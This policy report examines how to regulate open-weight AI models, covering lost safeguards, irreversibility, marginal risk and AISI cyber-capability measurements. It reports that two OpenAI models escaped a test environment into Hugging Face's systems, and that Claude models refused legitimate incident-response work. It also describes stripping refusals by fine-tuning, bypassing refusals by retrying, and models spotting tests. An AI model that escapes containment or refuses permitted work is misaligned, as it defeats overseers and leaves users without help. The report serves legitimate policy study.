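# Regulating open-weight AI models: safety protocols, design mandates and safeguards against misuse

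## Open-weight models and the controls a developer gives up

An open-weight AI model is one whose developer has published its weights, the numbers it learned in training, so that anyone can download them, run the model on their own machines and change how it behaves. The best-known AI products, such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models, are hosted models, which people can reach only through servers run by the developer or a partner. The difference matters to lawmakers because most of the tools for stopping misuse of a hosted model are on those servers. In 2024, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a safety bill for the most capable models. California has enacted other legislation, as have New York, Illinois and the European Union. One of the most disputed points has been how such rules should treat a model that its developer can no longer watch or switch off.

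### What a download contains

A language model is a long chain of arithmetic. It turns text into numbers, combines them with other numbers called weights through many layers, and calculates a probability for each possible next fragment of text. Training sets the weights by running the model over an enormous body of text and repeatedly adjusting each weight slightly in whichever direction improves the predictions. Software for running a finished model is free and easy to find, but the weights are expensive to produce, and anyone who has the file containing them has the product of that spending. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research synthesis on which nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations advised, puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars.

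Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters, or weights, according to the company's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog*. Moonshot released the weights on 27 July 2026 for developers to download, fine-tune and deploy, as Chang (2026) reported in *Moonshot AI opens Kimi K3 weights, challenging US closed-model economics*. The download was about 1.56 terabytes, according to TechNews' *月之暗面公開 Kimi K3 模型權重，成本效益高衝擊美國閉源陣營* (2026). At a little over half a byte per weight, the model fits on a hard drive that a student could buy.

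Running it is harder because the weights have to stay in fast memory while it runs. At this size, that takes a server full of specialised chips, though people without one can rent the capacity from a cloud company. Smaller models need less hardware. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes a model of 816 billion parameters that runs on two Apple desktop computers.

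"Open-weight" is a narrower term than "open source", though people often use the two interchangeably. In the lecture *Open Language Models*, Lambert (2026), who helped build the OLMo models, reserved "open source" for releases that include the training data and code as well as the weights, so that others can replicate the work. By that standard OLMo is open source, Kimi, DeepSeek and Meta's models are not, and Nvidia's Nemotron models, which come with much but not all of their training data, fall in between. Full openness is rare among prominent releases. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) checked sixteen notable ones and found none with the account of its training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires.

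The missing data and code matter less for safety law than one might expect, because a person needs them to rebuild a model from scratch but not to run or retrain it. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) makes this point in defining its subject by access to the weights alone, since that access lets someone repurpose a model.

Companies can also host open-weight models. Meta listed seven companies that sell access to Muse Spark Open over the internet. Moonshot began offering K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, through its own apps and API on 23 October 2026, and released the weights on 4 November. For those twelve days K3.1 Pro was available only as a hosted model, and Moonshot had every control over it that Anthropic has over Claude. Since then Moonshot has had most of those controls only over customers who stay with its own service.

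### What survives release

A developer that keeps its model's weights private has six main ways to limit what people do with the model. The table shows what happens to each when the developer publishes the weights.

| Control | On a hosted model | Once the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Extra training teaches the model to decline harmful requests | Survives in the file, but anyone with a copy can try to train it away |
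| Input and output filters | Separate software screens requests and answers | Does not survive by itself; whoever runs a copy decides whether to add filters |
| Usage monitoring | The developer logs requests and looks for patterns of misuse | Lost for every copy that runs elsewhere |
| Account bans | The developer cuts off a customer | Lost, since a private copy needs no account |
| Later patches | The developer replaces the model for all users at once | The developer can publish a corrected version, but cannot make anyone adopt it |
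| Withdrawal | The developer switches the model off | The developer can take down its own download page; existing copies go on working |

Refusal training is the only one of the six controls built into the weights, so it has to do more than it would in a hosted model, where the developer can rely on several layers of protection. Meta's model card for Muse Spark Open describes extra safety training to make the model more robust "as a standalone model without system guardrails" (quoted in Lambert, 2026, *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*). The card also recommends that anyone who deploys the model add guardrails suited to the use. That is sensible advice for a company building a customer-service tool, but someone who wants the model for an attack will ignore it.

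A developer that releases a model's weights can no longer patch every copy. If a researcher finds a prompt that gets past a hosted model's refusals, the developer can change the model or its filters that week, and every user gets the change whether they want it or not. With an open-weight model, users choose whether to install the fix, and those most likely to install it are the ones who were never going to exploit the flaw. Bengio and colleagues noted that products other companies have built on the model inherit the flaw too. They added that attackers can search an open-weight model for weaknesses at leisure and unobserved, then try what they find on similar closed models.

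Two facts soften the contrast between open-weight and hosted models. None of these controls is fully reliable on a hosted model either, since users find ways around refusals and banned customers can open new accounts, so the fair comparison is with imperfect controls. Much open-weight use also still passes through a host that can filter, log and ban. On OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many different hosted models, eight of the ten most used by volume of text in August 2026 were open-weight, by Mozilla's count.

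Still, a host's controls apply only to people who use that host. Bengio and colleagues thought that many users would have neither the skill nor the incentive to strip out safeguards, and were more concerned about a small number of highly motivated people. These people have the most reason to run a private copy.

### Fine-tuning and derivatives

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. The person doing it collects samples of the behaviour they want, such as medical notes in a hospital's house style or conversations in a language the original training data covered poorly. They then run the same weight-adjusting procedure on those samples for a short time, at a small fraction of the cost of the original training. Someone who has downloaded the weights can do this without involving anyone else. Some developers also sell fine-tuning of hosted models, but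 that runs on the developer's machines, where the developer can inspect the examples and refuse the job.

A derivative is any copy or modified version of a released model, including fine-tuned versions. Derivatives can multiply quickly. When the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, the US chipmaker Nvidia made a compressed version that stores the weights at lower precision and runs faster. Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, used Nvidia's version for its own security work. Three companies in two countries were therefore involved, but only Z.ai trained the model. By mid-2025, Hugging Face already hosted more than 200,000 text-generation models, according to Özcan and colleagues.

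Changes this small matter to legislators partly because they undermine testing. A developer may test a model thoroughly, find that it refuses to help with weapons, and publish it. Someone else can then fine-tune the refusals away for very little money, and the test results won't apply to the modified model. Özcan and colleagues also pointed to research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safety training while adapting it for a harmless purpose, and standard evaluations often failed to flag the damage.

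A model derived from released weights can also be more capable than the original. K3.1 Pro, a further-trained version of K3, scored 61.2% on Moonshot's in-house test of long coding tasks, compared with 55.95% for K3, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. Moonshot spent heavily on the extra training, so the result is weak evidence of what an amateur could do.

Modified versions of a model make "model" hard to define in law. If every derivative counts as a new model, a hospital that fine-tunes one for its own notes could have to file the same paperwork as the laboratory that spent hundreds of millions training it. But if derivatives don't count, anyone can alter a model that went through the required tests, and no rule applies to the untested result.

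### Who publishes open-weight models

Most of the strongest open-weight models at the end of 2026 come from China. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) names Z.ai's GLM 5.3, Moonshot's Kimi K3, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash and Alibaba's Qwen3.8. Seven of the eight open-weight models in OpenRouter's August top ten were also Chinese. That ranking is only a rough measure of usage because it excludes traffic sent directly to developers and all use of private copies.

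American companies began releasing open-weight models again in the autumn. Meta released Muse Spark Open on 15 October, the same week the start-up Reflection announced its first model, Beam. Lambert estimated that without those two, more than twenty Chinese open-weight models would have ranked above the best Western one. On 1 December Amazon (2026) released Ergo, a model for software engineering and other long tasks. Mistral, in France, is the best-known European developer.

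In early December, K3.1 Pro ranked first among open-weight models on the index used in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), about three months behind the best hosted models. Ergo ranked first among the American open-weight models. *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (TechNode, 2026) reported that K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, the same number as K3, and uses about 104 billion at each step, and that Huawei has announced support for running it on Huawei chips. So the model that poses the greatest challenge to a safety law comes from a company over which legislators in Sacramento or Brussels have limited power, and a resident of either city with a fast connection can download it in an afternoon.

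### What users get from openness

The most obvious attraction of open-weight models is price. Moonshot charges $2 per million tokens (fragments of text) that a customer sends to K3.1 Pro and $10 per million that the model produces, half the price of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Where the licence allows it, other companies can host the same weights and compete on price. Running a model oneself can still be expensive. In a developer survey that Mozilla published, high infrastructure or computing costs were the most common complaint about open models, at 27%.

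Open-weight models can also help protect privacy, because a bank or hospital can run one on its own machines without sending its records to anyone. Providers of hosted models offer contracts that promise not to retain a customer's data. That is enough for many customers, but they have to trust the provider to keep its promise.

Control over the model is a related benefit. Amazon said its customers had asked for open weights because they wanted to run a model on their own hardware or customise it with their own data. Because the developer has given up the controls in the table above, it cannot retire or alter a model that a customer has built its business around, or cut off the customer's access. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) added speed and reliability, since a drone or a car with a model on board does not have to wait for a distant server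 or depend on a connection. That argument is sound for small models but has less bearing on laws aimed at the most capable ones, because a model like K3.1 Pro is too large to run on a drone.

Researchers gain the most distinctive benefit, since they can inspect an open-weight model's internals, retrain it and measure what changes, which a hosted service seldom permits. Brookings argued that this scrutiny can make open systems the basis for more secure ones. Bengio and colleagues more cautiously wrote that having more people study a model makes it more likely, but not certain, that someone will find its flaws.

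The same open-weight model can help both defenders and attackers, as an episode from July 2026 recounted by Brookings shows. Two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and got into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face's staff first asked Claude models to help investigate the intrusion, but the models refused much of the work because their safeguards did not distinguish between analysing an attack and carrying one out. The staff then turned to Nvidia's version of GLM-5.2, which helped them, though an attacker with the same weights could have asked for the same kind of help.

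### What a law has to settle

Publishing a model's weights removes most of the developer's controls at once, so legislators can count on someone being able to act only before release. The law could require the developer to first write a safety plan, run particular tests (perhaps on versions that the testers have deliberately fine-tuned for harm), build technical features into the model, or get a regulator's consent. There is no agreement even on whether the rules for open-weight models should be stricter or looser. Bengio and colleagues recorded proposals to hold some open-weight models to stricter requirements than others and proposals to exempt them from rules that hosted models must meet.

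Responsibility for harm after release could fall on the original developer, the person who fine-tuned the model, the company that hosts it or the user who did the harm. Bengio and colleagues found it unclear who should be accountable when someone modifies an open-weight model for harmful ends. A law that holds only the original developer liable covers changes the developer cannot see or prevent, and may deter it from releasing the model's weights at all. If liability falls on whoever last changed the model, that person may be anonymous and unable to pay damages.

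## Why a release cannot be undone, and how much that matters

The argument for placing a developer's duties before release has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Once people have downloaded a model's weights, nobody can get all the copies back.
2. Nobody can add safeguards to the copies people already have.
3. A model's dangerous abilities may come to light only after release, or may grow later as people build better tools around it.
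4. So someone has to decide whether the model is safe to publish before publishing it, and has to allow for what the tests may have missed.

Hardly anyone disputes that developers cannot recall downloaded copies of a model. People disagree about how much harm this adds when other free models exist and hosted models have weaknesses too.

### Getting the copies back

Meta's release of LLaMA in 2023 shows how hard it is to recall a model. On 24 February, Meta offered LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 billion to 65 billion parameters, to researchers who applied for access and agreed to a non-commercial licence. A week later, according to *Runaway LLaMA*, someone posted a link to the whole package on the message board 4chan. The link used BitTorrent, which lets downloaders pass pieces of a file to one another, so there was no central server to shut down. CyberScoop soon found the model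 easily available through a variety of torrents.

Meta (2023) tried to contain the leak by sending a takedown notice, dated 20 March, to GitHub, the main site for sharing code. GitHub then acted against a network of 403 linked repositories. That made the files harder to find by chance, but a notice to GitHub could not remove the copies shared over BitTorrent. Some developers choose BitTorrent for this reason. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report from the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, gives the example of Mistral, which published its Mixtral 8x7B model that way.

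Takedowns still have some value. Bengio and colleagues considered removal from the main hosting sites a significant barrier to many casual malicious users. NTIA also pointed out that large or heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, where legal demands have more effect. Kimi K3 has about 43 times as many parameters as the largest LLaMA, so a person who kept a copy on a hard drive after a takedown could still struggle to find a company willing to run it. A government or a well-funded criminal group would have less trouble. A release cannot be undone, but for the very largest models a takedown might considerably reduce the number of people able to use their copies.

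The LLaMA leak is much weaker evidence about harm. LLaMA outperformed GPT-3, which was then nearly three years old, but it was not very capable by later standards. Much of what people did with the leaked files was useful tinkering.

### Fixing copies people already have

The release of Kimi K3 shows how little time a developer can have to fix a model before its weights are public. Moonshot released the model as a hosted service on 16 July 2026 and said it would publish the weights by 27 July. On 23 July two government testing bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They found that K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting to write exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw) or to attack a simulated network.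 Moonshot then had four days to make a correction that would be included in every copy of the published weights. After that, anyone with a copy could choose whether to install a correction.

Less may have been lost than it seems when those four days ran out, if only refusal training was at stake. When AISI's staff tested another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, it occasionally refused, and they got past the refusals by asking again a few times. A better patch would mainly have stopped people who weren't trying very hard. The bigger loss is of monitoring and account bans, which don't depend on the model refusing.

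### Dangers that show up late

Tests before release can miss things, partly because testers have much less time than users do collectively. Bengio and colleagues reported that models have also become better at telling a test from real use, which makes a reassuring result harder to trust. People can also do more with the same weights as software and hardware improve. After the LLaMA leak, Mondaq recounted, hobbyists got the 65-billion-parameter version running on a single Nvidia chip and the 13-billion version on a MacBook, without any further changes by Meta. Stanford researchers made a variant, Alpaca, that could run on a phone.

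Z.ai's GLM-5.3 is a more worrying example. On 14 August 2026, Z.ai warned that the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks of testing, as reported in Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Firefox's developers publish security fixes in the browser's public code before the update reaches users. On 29 October, a report listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* described how GLM-5.3 worked backwards from those fixes to the flaws they repaired, and produced working attacks on six releases of Firefox at roughly $1,000 each. Each attack needed one click from the victim.

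This supports the premise only in part. Z.ai knew before release that the model was strong at this kind of work, and had trained it to be. Outsiders later added a cheap, practical method and gave its price. It may be more common for developers to know roughly which abilities are dangerous and learn afterwards how little effort it takes to use them.

A model can also become less dangerous after release, because it does not improve by itself while the software it might attack gets patched and defenders get newer tools. A model that could break into a well-maintained network in 2026 may be useless against the same network in 2029. The premise requires only that a model could prove more dangerous than expected, but estimates of how much more dangerous should account for both increases and decreases over time.

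### What the argument establishes

The premises hold well enough to support a conclusion about when to release weights, but they do not show that a developer should keep them private. A developer that waits can still decide whether to publish, an option it loses once the weights are out. Waiting is useful only if the developer learns something in the meantime. If nobody tests the model, the delay only postpones the benefits to users. Z.ai's two-week wait was useful if the security partners with early access could find problems and Z.ai was prepared to act on them.

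*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai's temporary hold with the practice of OpenAI and Anthropic, which continue to require organisations to register before using their strongest models for security work. It also says that the episode gave both sides of the debate some support. Z.ai, a developer of open-weight models, took the danger seriously and acted before release, as the irreversibility argument recommends, and then released the weights.

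Requiring evidence before restricting a model also creates a circular problem. NTIA observed that most research on these models' capabilities uses models that are already public, so evidence that would justify restricting a model might emerge only after its release. But it also warned that prohibiting releases would cut off such evidence. Testing hosted models before their weights are released is one way to avoid this problem, and the K3 assessment was an early attempt to do so.

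### Marginal risk

The main objection to the irreversibility argument is that a release can be permanent and still add little risk. This would be the case if an equally capable model is already free to download, or if the model provides information that anyone can find with a search engine. Marginal risk is the risk a release adds beyond what people could already do.

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into a six-step procedure based on how computer-security specialists analyse threats. The paper applies the procedure to software that automatically searches for security flaws and to sexual images of real people altered without their consent. The table summarises its findings as of February 2024.

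| Step | Automated search for software flaws | Altered sexual images |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify the threat and who would carry it out | Lone hackers, small groups or states look for flaws to exploit | Individuals and online groups target people they know, or public figures |
| 2. Existing risk without open models | Attackers already have free tools for this | Photoshop and face-swapping tools; one Telegram bot made over 100,000 images |
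| 3. Existing defences | Layered security, and rewards for people who report flaws | Platforms can remove known images |
| 4. Evidence of added risk | No known case of attackers succeeding with an open model | Non-experts can make images of specific people, and have done so |
| 5. Ease of defending against the added risk | Defenders can use the same models and know their own systems better | Hard, since the models run on a phone or laptop |
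| 6. Uncertainties and assumptions | Defenders keep their lead in tools | Models already released will go on being misused |
| Verdict | Low | Considerable |

The two verdicts differ even though a developer can recall neither an image generator nor a language model. The framework's strength is that it makes people argue about a particular harm, with particular attackers and defences, instead of "openness" in general, as they had before. Kapoor and colleagues also applied the six steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six of them. They added that an incomplete study is not necessarily wrong, but isn't enough on its own to show that open models had increased the risk.

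They acknowledged that the framework cannot weigh added risks against added benefits, so it cannot determine whether a developer should release a model. They also acknowledged that it does not cover harms nobody has thought of yet. That omission is serious here because unforeseen dangers are a large part of why permanence is frightening. The low verdict on hacking in the sixth row of the table also deserves a second look, because it depended on defenders continuing to have better access to the best tools and on the balance between attack and defence not shifting dramatically as models improved.

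The framework advises comparing each model with what already exists, but most evaluations still do not do this systematically, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026). The paper also warns that a comparison on release day does not establish how much harm may follow once people have fine-tuned the model, and it proposes repeat evaluations when certain changes occur. These can show defenders what to prepare for, but they come too late to change the release.

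### The NTIA report of July 2024

The US government adopted marginal risk as its test that summer. President Biden had ordered a report on models with widely available weights, and NTIA wrote it after receiving 332 public comments. NTIA counted a risk as marginal only if it was greater with open weights than with hosted models, and greater than the risk from other technology, including search engines and smaller AI models. Future releases also had to add to the risk from what was already public, since a restriction can do little about weights that people already have.

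On that test, the agency found too little evidence to justify restrictions or to rule them out for the future. It advised the government instead to collect evidence, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and act if a threshold was crossed. The possible actions went as far as barring a model's release. The agency admitted that the government did not yet have the capacity to monitor or respond to many of these risks.

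People who cite marginal risk often leave out NTIA's caveat that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not by itself make it wise to distribute an unsafe open model. The marginal risk approach was meant to stop governments from treating open models more harshly than comparable technology, and it does not imply that the existing level of risk is acceptable.

The report also introduced the "policymaking runway", a useful measure of the time between a leading hosted model gaining an ability and an open-weight model matching it. During that time, a government can study the ability while the hosted model's developer can still control it, and prepare for its arrival in open-weight models that nobody can control.

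Much has changed since, mostly in ways that would call for a fresh look. In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues knew of no attackers who had used open models to automate the search for software flaws, and NTIA wrote that no current model, open or closed, gave more help with biological or chemical weapons than the internet did. By 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, several companies were adding safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices trying to make biological weapons. In July 2026 K3, given initial access, completed AISI's simulated attack on a corporate network in one of ten attempts. The network was small, weakly defended and built to be breakable, so the test was much easier than breaking into a real bank, but no open model could have come close to completing it when NTIA wrote.

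Monitoring has also improved. CAISI evaluated Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025 and has since tested GLM-5.2 and K3. This is close to the first two steps NTIA recommended, but it does not include acting on the results. Proposals to make such tests compulsory had not been adopted by the end of 2026.

### How long the lead lasts

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) is the most careful public estimate of how long open-weight models take to match hosted models at hacking. AISI ran both kinds of model on the same tests, paired each open-weight model with the hosted model it roughly matched, and counted the months between their releases.

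The first of two kinds of test was a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a weak code, at four levels of difficulty from technical non-expert to expert. Each model had five attempts at each task, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

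The second kind of test was a set of simulated networks that a model had to attack from start to finish without help. The main one, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI thinks a human expert would need around 20 hours to finish it. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was released just under seven months earlier. Together, the two kinds of test give a lag of four to seven months. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

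AISI acknowledged several weaknesses in its test. It is less confident in the seven-month figure because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks. It did not try hard to get the best performance out of the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. The simulated networks have no defenders. The result covers only hacking and does not show how far behind open models are in biology. The test also came too early to show how soon open models would match Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the two hosted models that in April 2026 had made some of the largest jumps AISI had seen.

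Other measurements differ, partly because they measure different things. In October 2026, Epoch AI put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on its own combined index of hacking tests. In May, it had found an average lag of four months on general ability. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on tests whose questions are public and eight to ten months on private ones. A likely reason is that developers can train towards a public test, knowingly or not. GLM-5.3 beat the leading American models of the time, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on CyberGym, a public test of finding known flaws, according to Axios. It came behind both on ExploitBench, which tests the harder job of turning flaws into working attacks.

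The gap appears to be larger on long and difficult operations. In the joint AISI and CAISI tests, K3 reached step 17 of "The Last Ones" on average, while the best American models reached 28.5. K3 never ran code of its choosing on the target in 41 exploit tasks, while the best models did so in about 20. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* attributed the remaining difference more to reliability over long operations than to knowledge of security. But a patient attacker can make up for some of that unreliability by trying again, which is cheap. AISI estimated that one full-length run on the simulated network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

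### A worked illustration

Irreversibility and marginal risk point in opposite directions, and a small formula shows how they combine. The numbers below are invented for illustration and are not estimates for any real model.

Suppose a developer has a strong hosted model and is thinking of publishing its weights. There is a chance p that the model has a dangerous ability that the tests missed. If it does, misuse causes harm worth h per month. Had the model stayed hosted, the developer would have noticed and withdrawn it after t months. With the weights public, the harm goes on until defences are ready, after D months. But if somebody else would have published an equivalent model after L months, the harm from then on would have happened anyway, and the release does not add it. So the count stops at L or D, whichever comes first, and the first t months drop out because they would have been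 harmful either way:

added harm = p × h × (min(L, D) − t)

If the bracket is negative, the added harm is zero. Suppose p = 0.05 and h = $2 billion, so the expected harm is $0.1 billion for each month counted. Let t be half a month.

| Months until an equivalent is free (L) | Months until defences are ready (D) | Months that count | Added harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 24 | 23.5 | $2.35 billion |
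| 6 | 24 | 5.5 | $0.55 billion |
| 6 | 3 | 2.5 | $0.25 billion |
| 0.5 | 24 | 0 | $0 |

The release is equally irreversible in every row, but the rows differ in how long that matters. With a six-month lag, which is within AISI's range, the harm the developer has to count falls by more than three quarters but is still over half a billion dollars. People who call irreversibility decisive are in effect assuming that L and D are both long, and people who dismiss it are assuming that one of them is close to t.

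The formula omits the benefits of release, so a positive result does not show that a model should be withheld. It also assumes the same harm every month, which is a bad approximation for a one-time catastrophe. If the danger is a pandemic, most of the harm may come from a single use of the model in the first few weeks, and it matters little that an equivalent model would have been freely available a few months later.

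AISI's figure also fits only some developers. It measures the delay between the hosted frontier and the open one, so it is a reasonable L for a company like Anthropic, if it published the weights of its newest model. Moonshot is already at the open frontier, so its L is the time until the next developer of open-weight models catches up. No one has published a good estimate of that time, and it could well be shorter than AISI's figure.

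### When each developer counts on the next

The last row of the table is troubling. Suppose five developers finish similar models in the same month, all with the same hidden danger. Each expects that if it holds back, another will publish within two weeks, so it sets L at half a month, calculates that its own release adds nothing, and publishes. The harm then runs for the full 24 months. Keeping all five models hosted and withdrawing them after two weeks would have avoided $2.35 billion of expected harm, which none of the developers included in its calculation.

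The same error occurs when the releases are six months apart. The first developer publishes at once and counts only $0.55 billion, because it expects a rival to follow in six months. When the rival publishes, it counts nothing, because an equivalent model is already free. Neither developer counts the remaining $1.8 billion.

Each developer has correctly worked out the effect of its own choice, given what the others will do. A legislature faces a different question, because a law can change what several developers do at once. If the law binds all of them, L is the time until someone outside its reach releases an equivalent model. For an American statute, that someone is probably in China, so L may be months rather than years. The law's benefit would then be the $0.55 billion rather than the $2.35 billion, but it would still give defenders several months to prepare.

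Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, doubts that restricting open models would do any net good. He argues that without supervised alternatives, restrictions push people towards foreign providers and informal channels, where there is less oversight than before. His evidence is mostly about computer chips, including an American prosecution over at least $160 million worth of smuggled Nvidia processors. Chips are an imperfect comparison, because smuggling shows that people will work around a restriction when the goods exist somewhere, while weights that a developer has never published would have to be stolen first. The objection is stronger against rules on using foreign open models than against a duty to test one's own before release. Hedlin made a related argument against an American ban, saying it would leave the world's open models to China and make them less safe.

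A second problem builds up over successive releases, even when nobody is relying on a rival. Bengio and colleagues noted that small increases in risk can add up to a large one, although each looked acceptable when it happened. GLM-5.2 reached step 11 of AISI's simulated attack on average, and K3, released the following month, reached step 17. K3 was a moderate advance over GLM-5.2, and its successor will look like a moderate advance over K3. NTIA's third condition compares a new model only with those already public, so a series of such steps could lead to a model that completes the attack without any single release standing out. A legislature can guard against this by fixing the comparison at a date or at a level of ability, but the rule would then become nominally stricter as public models improve.

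### Attackers and defenders

A public dispute in July 2026 centred on D in the formula, the time until defences are ready. K3 had alarmed Silicon Valley by coming close to American models at a much lower price, and the Trump administration was considering action against open models. On 24 July, a group of companies including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026). Google and OpenAI initially stayed out but joined over the weekend.

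The signatories conceded that once released, "the weights are beyond the original developer's control", but argued that openness helps defenders. They said attackers will use advanced AI regardless of the law, so defenders need models of comparable strength, and a large community examining a model will find and repair more flaws than one company can. They compared open models to open-source software, which runs most of the internet and which many people trust because anyone can check it. They also argued that if there were only a few closed models, each would be a single point of failure.

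Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied the following Monday in a post that Anthropic published. He denied that the company had ever wanted a ban on open-weight models and called those without dangerous abilities a public good. He wrote that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would not help, because the people he worried about were unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. But he rejected the claim that broad access necessarily favours defenders. He feared that in biology it would favour attackers, because a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with easily obtained materials, while developing and distributing a defence takes years, even at the pace of the American Covid vaccine programme. He proposed mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed.

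Each side had money at stake, which is a reason to judge the arguments on their merits and not by who made them. Anthropic sells access to hosted models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reported that critics including David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, accused it of using safety to protect that business. Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models, and several other signatories make their money by hosting them.

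The letter's argument is strongest for software, where a patch can remove a flaw from millions of machines once a defender finds it. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* describes how the Firefox team used an early version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities for a single release. An earlier search with Opus 4.6 had led to 22 fixes. Hugging Face specifically needed open weights in July, when hosted models refused to help it against an intruder and it used GLM-5.2 instead.

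But the Firefox fixes came from privileged access to a hosted model before attackers had a comparable one, so they are better evidence for giving defenders a head start than for releasing models openly. A patch also protects people only once it reaches them, and Epoch AI's exploits attacked Firefox in the gap between a fix's publication and its delivery. That gap is longer for organisations with old equipment and small staffs than it is for a browser. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, has argued that a system which stops one attack can stop millions more. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* contrasts this with the view of a critic, Papadatos, that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot.

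Amodei's claim of an asymmetry in biology seems right about defence, since nobody can protect a whole population overnight. It is less clear whether published models would give an attacker much help. As NTIA pointed out, making a pathogen takes laboratory skill and equipment as well as information, and there is no public estimate of the lag in biology to compare with AISI's for hacking. Amodei himself wrote "may", and wanted testing to settle the question. If he is right, D for biology is so long that it drops out of the formula, leaving only L. The first developer to publish a model with that ability would then be responsible for a great deal of harm, and it would be a poor excuse to say that someone else was about to publish one.

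### Hosted models can get out too

The comparison so far has assumed that a hosted model stays under its developer's control. The letter's signatories reasonably objected to this assumption, since thieves can steal weights. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case as of December 2025, but cited research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers. Stolen weights would be as impossible to recover as published ones, and the thief could remove the safeguards from a model that is, on average, more capable than any open one.

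The possibility of theft reduces the added harm of publishing, but theft would have to be nearly certain to remove almost all of it. Suppose, in the same illustration, there is a one-in-ten chance that thieves take the hosted model's weights at the start and spread them as widely as a release would. Publishing then makes a difference only in the other nine cases, so the added harm falls from $2.35 billion to about $2.1 billion. Most thieves would probably also keep the weights to themselves. Theft by a hostile state would still be dangerous, but in a different way from giving the weights to everybody.

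The added harm of publishing a model also depends on how long misuse of a hosted model would go undetected. The formula allowed two weeks for the developer to notice a problem and withdraw the model, but noticing may take longer. As Kapoor and colleagues pointed out, a request to find flaws in a program looks much the same whether it comes from a security professional or a criminal. If detection takes three months instead of two weeks, the added harm of publishing with L at six months falls from $0.55 billion to $0.3 billion, because the hosted model would have done more damage. Access to fine-tuning also makes hosted models easier to misuse. Gomes cites an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, a hosted model, through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, with as few as ten examples and for less than 20 cents. The same researchers also undid the safety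 training of Meta's Llama 2. OpenAI could respond by changing or closing its service, but Meta did not have that option with Llama 2.

The third way out is distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another so that it picks up some of the older model's abilities at a fraction of the cost. A rival needs an account, or perhaps several thousand, but does not need the weights. Amodei wrote that distillation on an industrial scale can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the American frontier. If so, keeping a model hosted does not hold L fixed, because any customer could use its answers to train the open model that will replace it. The letter's signatories stressed that distillation is also an ordinary research technique and asked lawmakers not to restrict it wholesale. Both sides wanted targeted legal measures against unlawful copying, and neither wanted to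 ban open weights to prevent it.

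## Safety protocols, design mandates and testing mandates

A legislature that wants developers to act before release can specify a safeguard they must install, a test they must run or a harm they must avoid, or it can require them to write and follow their own plan. Regulators of food and chemicals faced the same choice decades ago, and research on their decisions helps explain why so many AI safety laws require plans.

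### Four kinds of rule

Several kinds of safety rule could apply to a beef-packing plant. A design mandate requires a particular technical feature, such as a steam chamber through which every carcass must pass. A testing mandate requires particular tests, or tests by a particular body, such as a laboratory check for bacteria on every batch. An outcome standard, such as a ban on selling contaminated meat, sets the result and lets the company choose the means. A law can also require the company to study its own plant, write down where contamination could get in and what it will do about it, and follow that plan. In AI law, such a plan is called a safety protocol.

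In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer (2003) sorted rules by the stage of a company's work they govern. Design mandates, which they called technology-based, govern the company's actions. Outcome standards, or performance-based rules, govern the results. Management-based rules govern planning, and include requirements to have a safety protocol.

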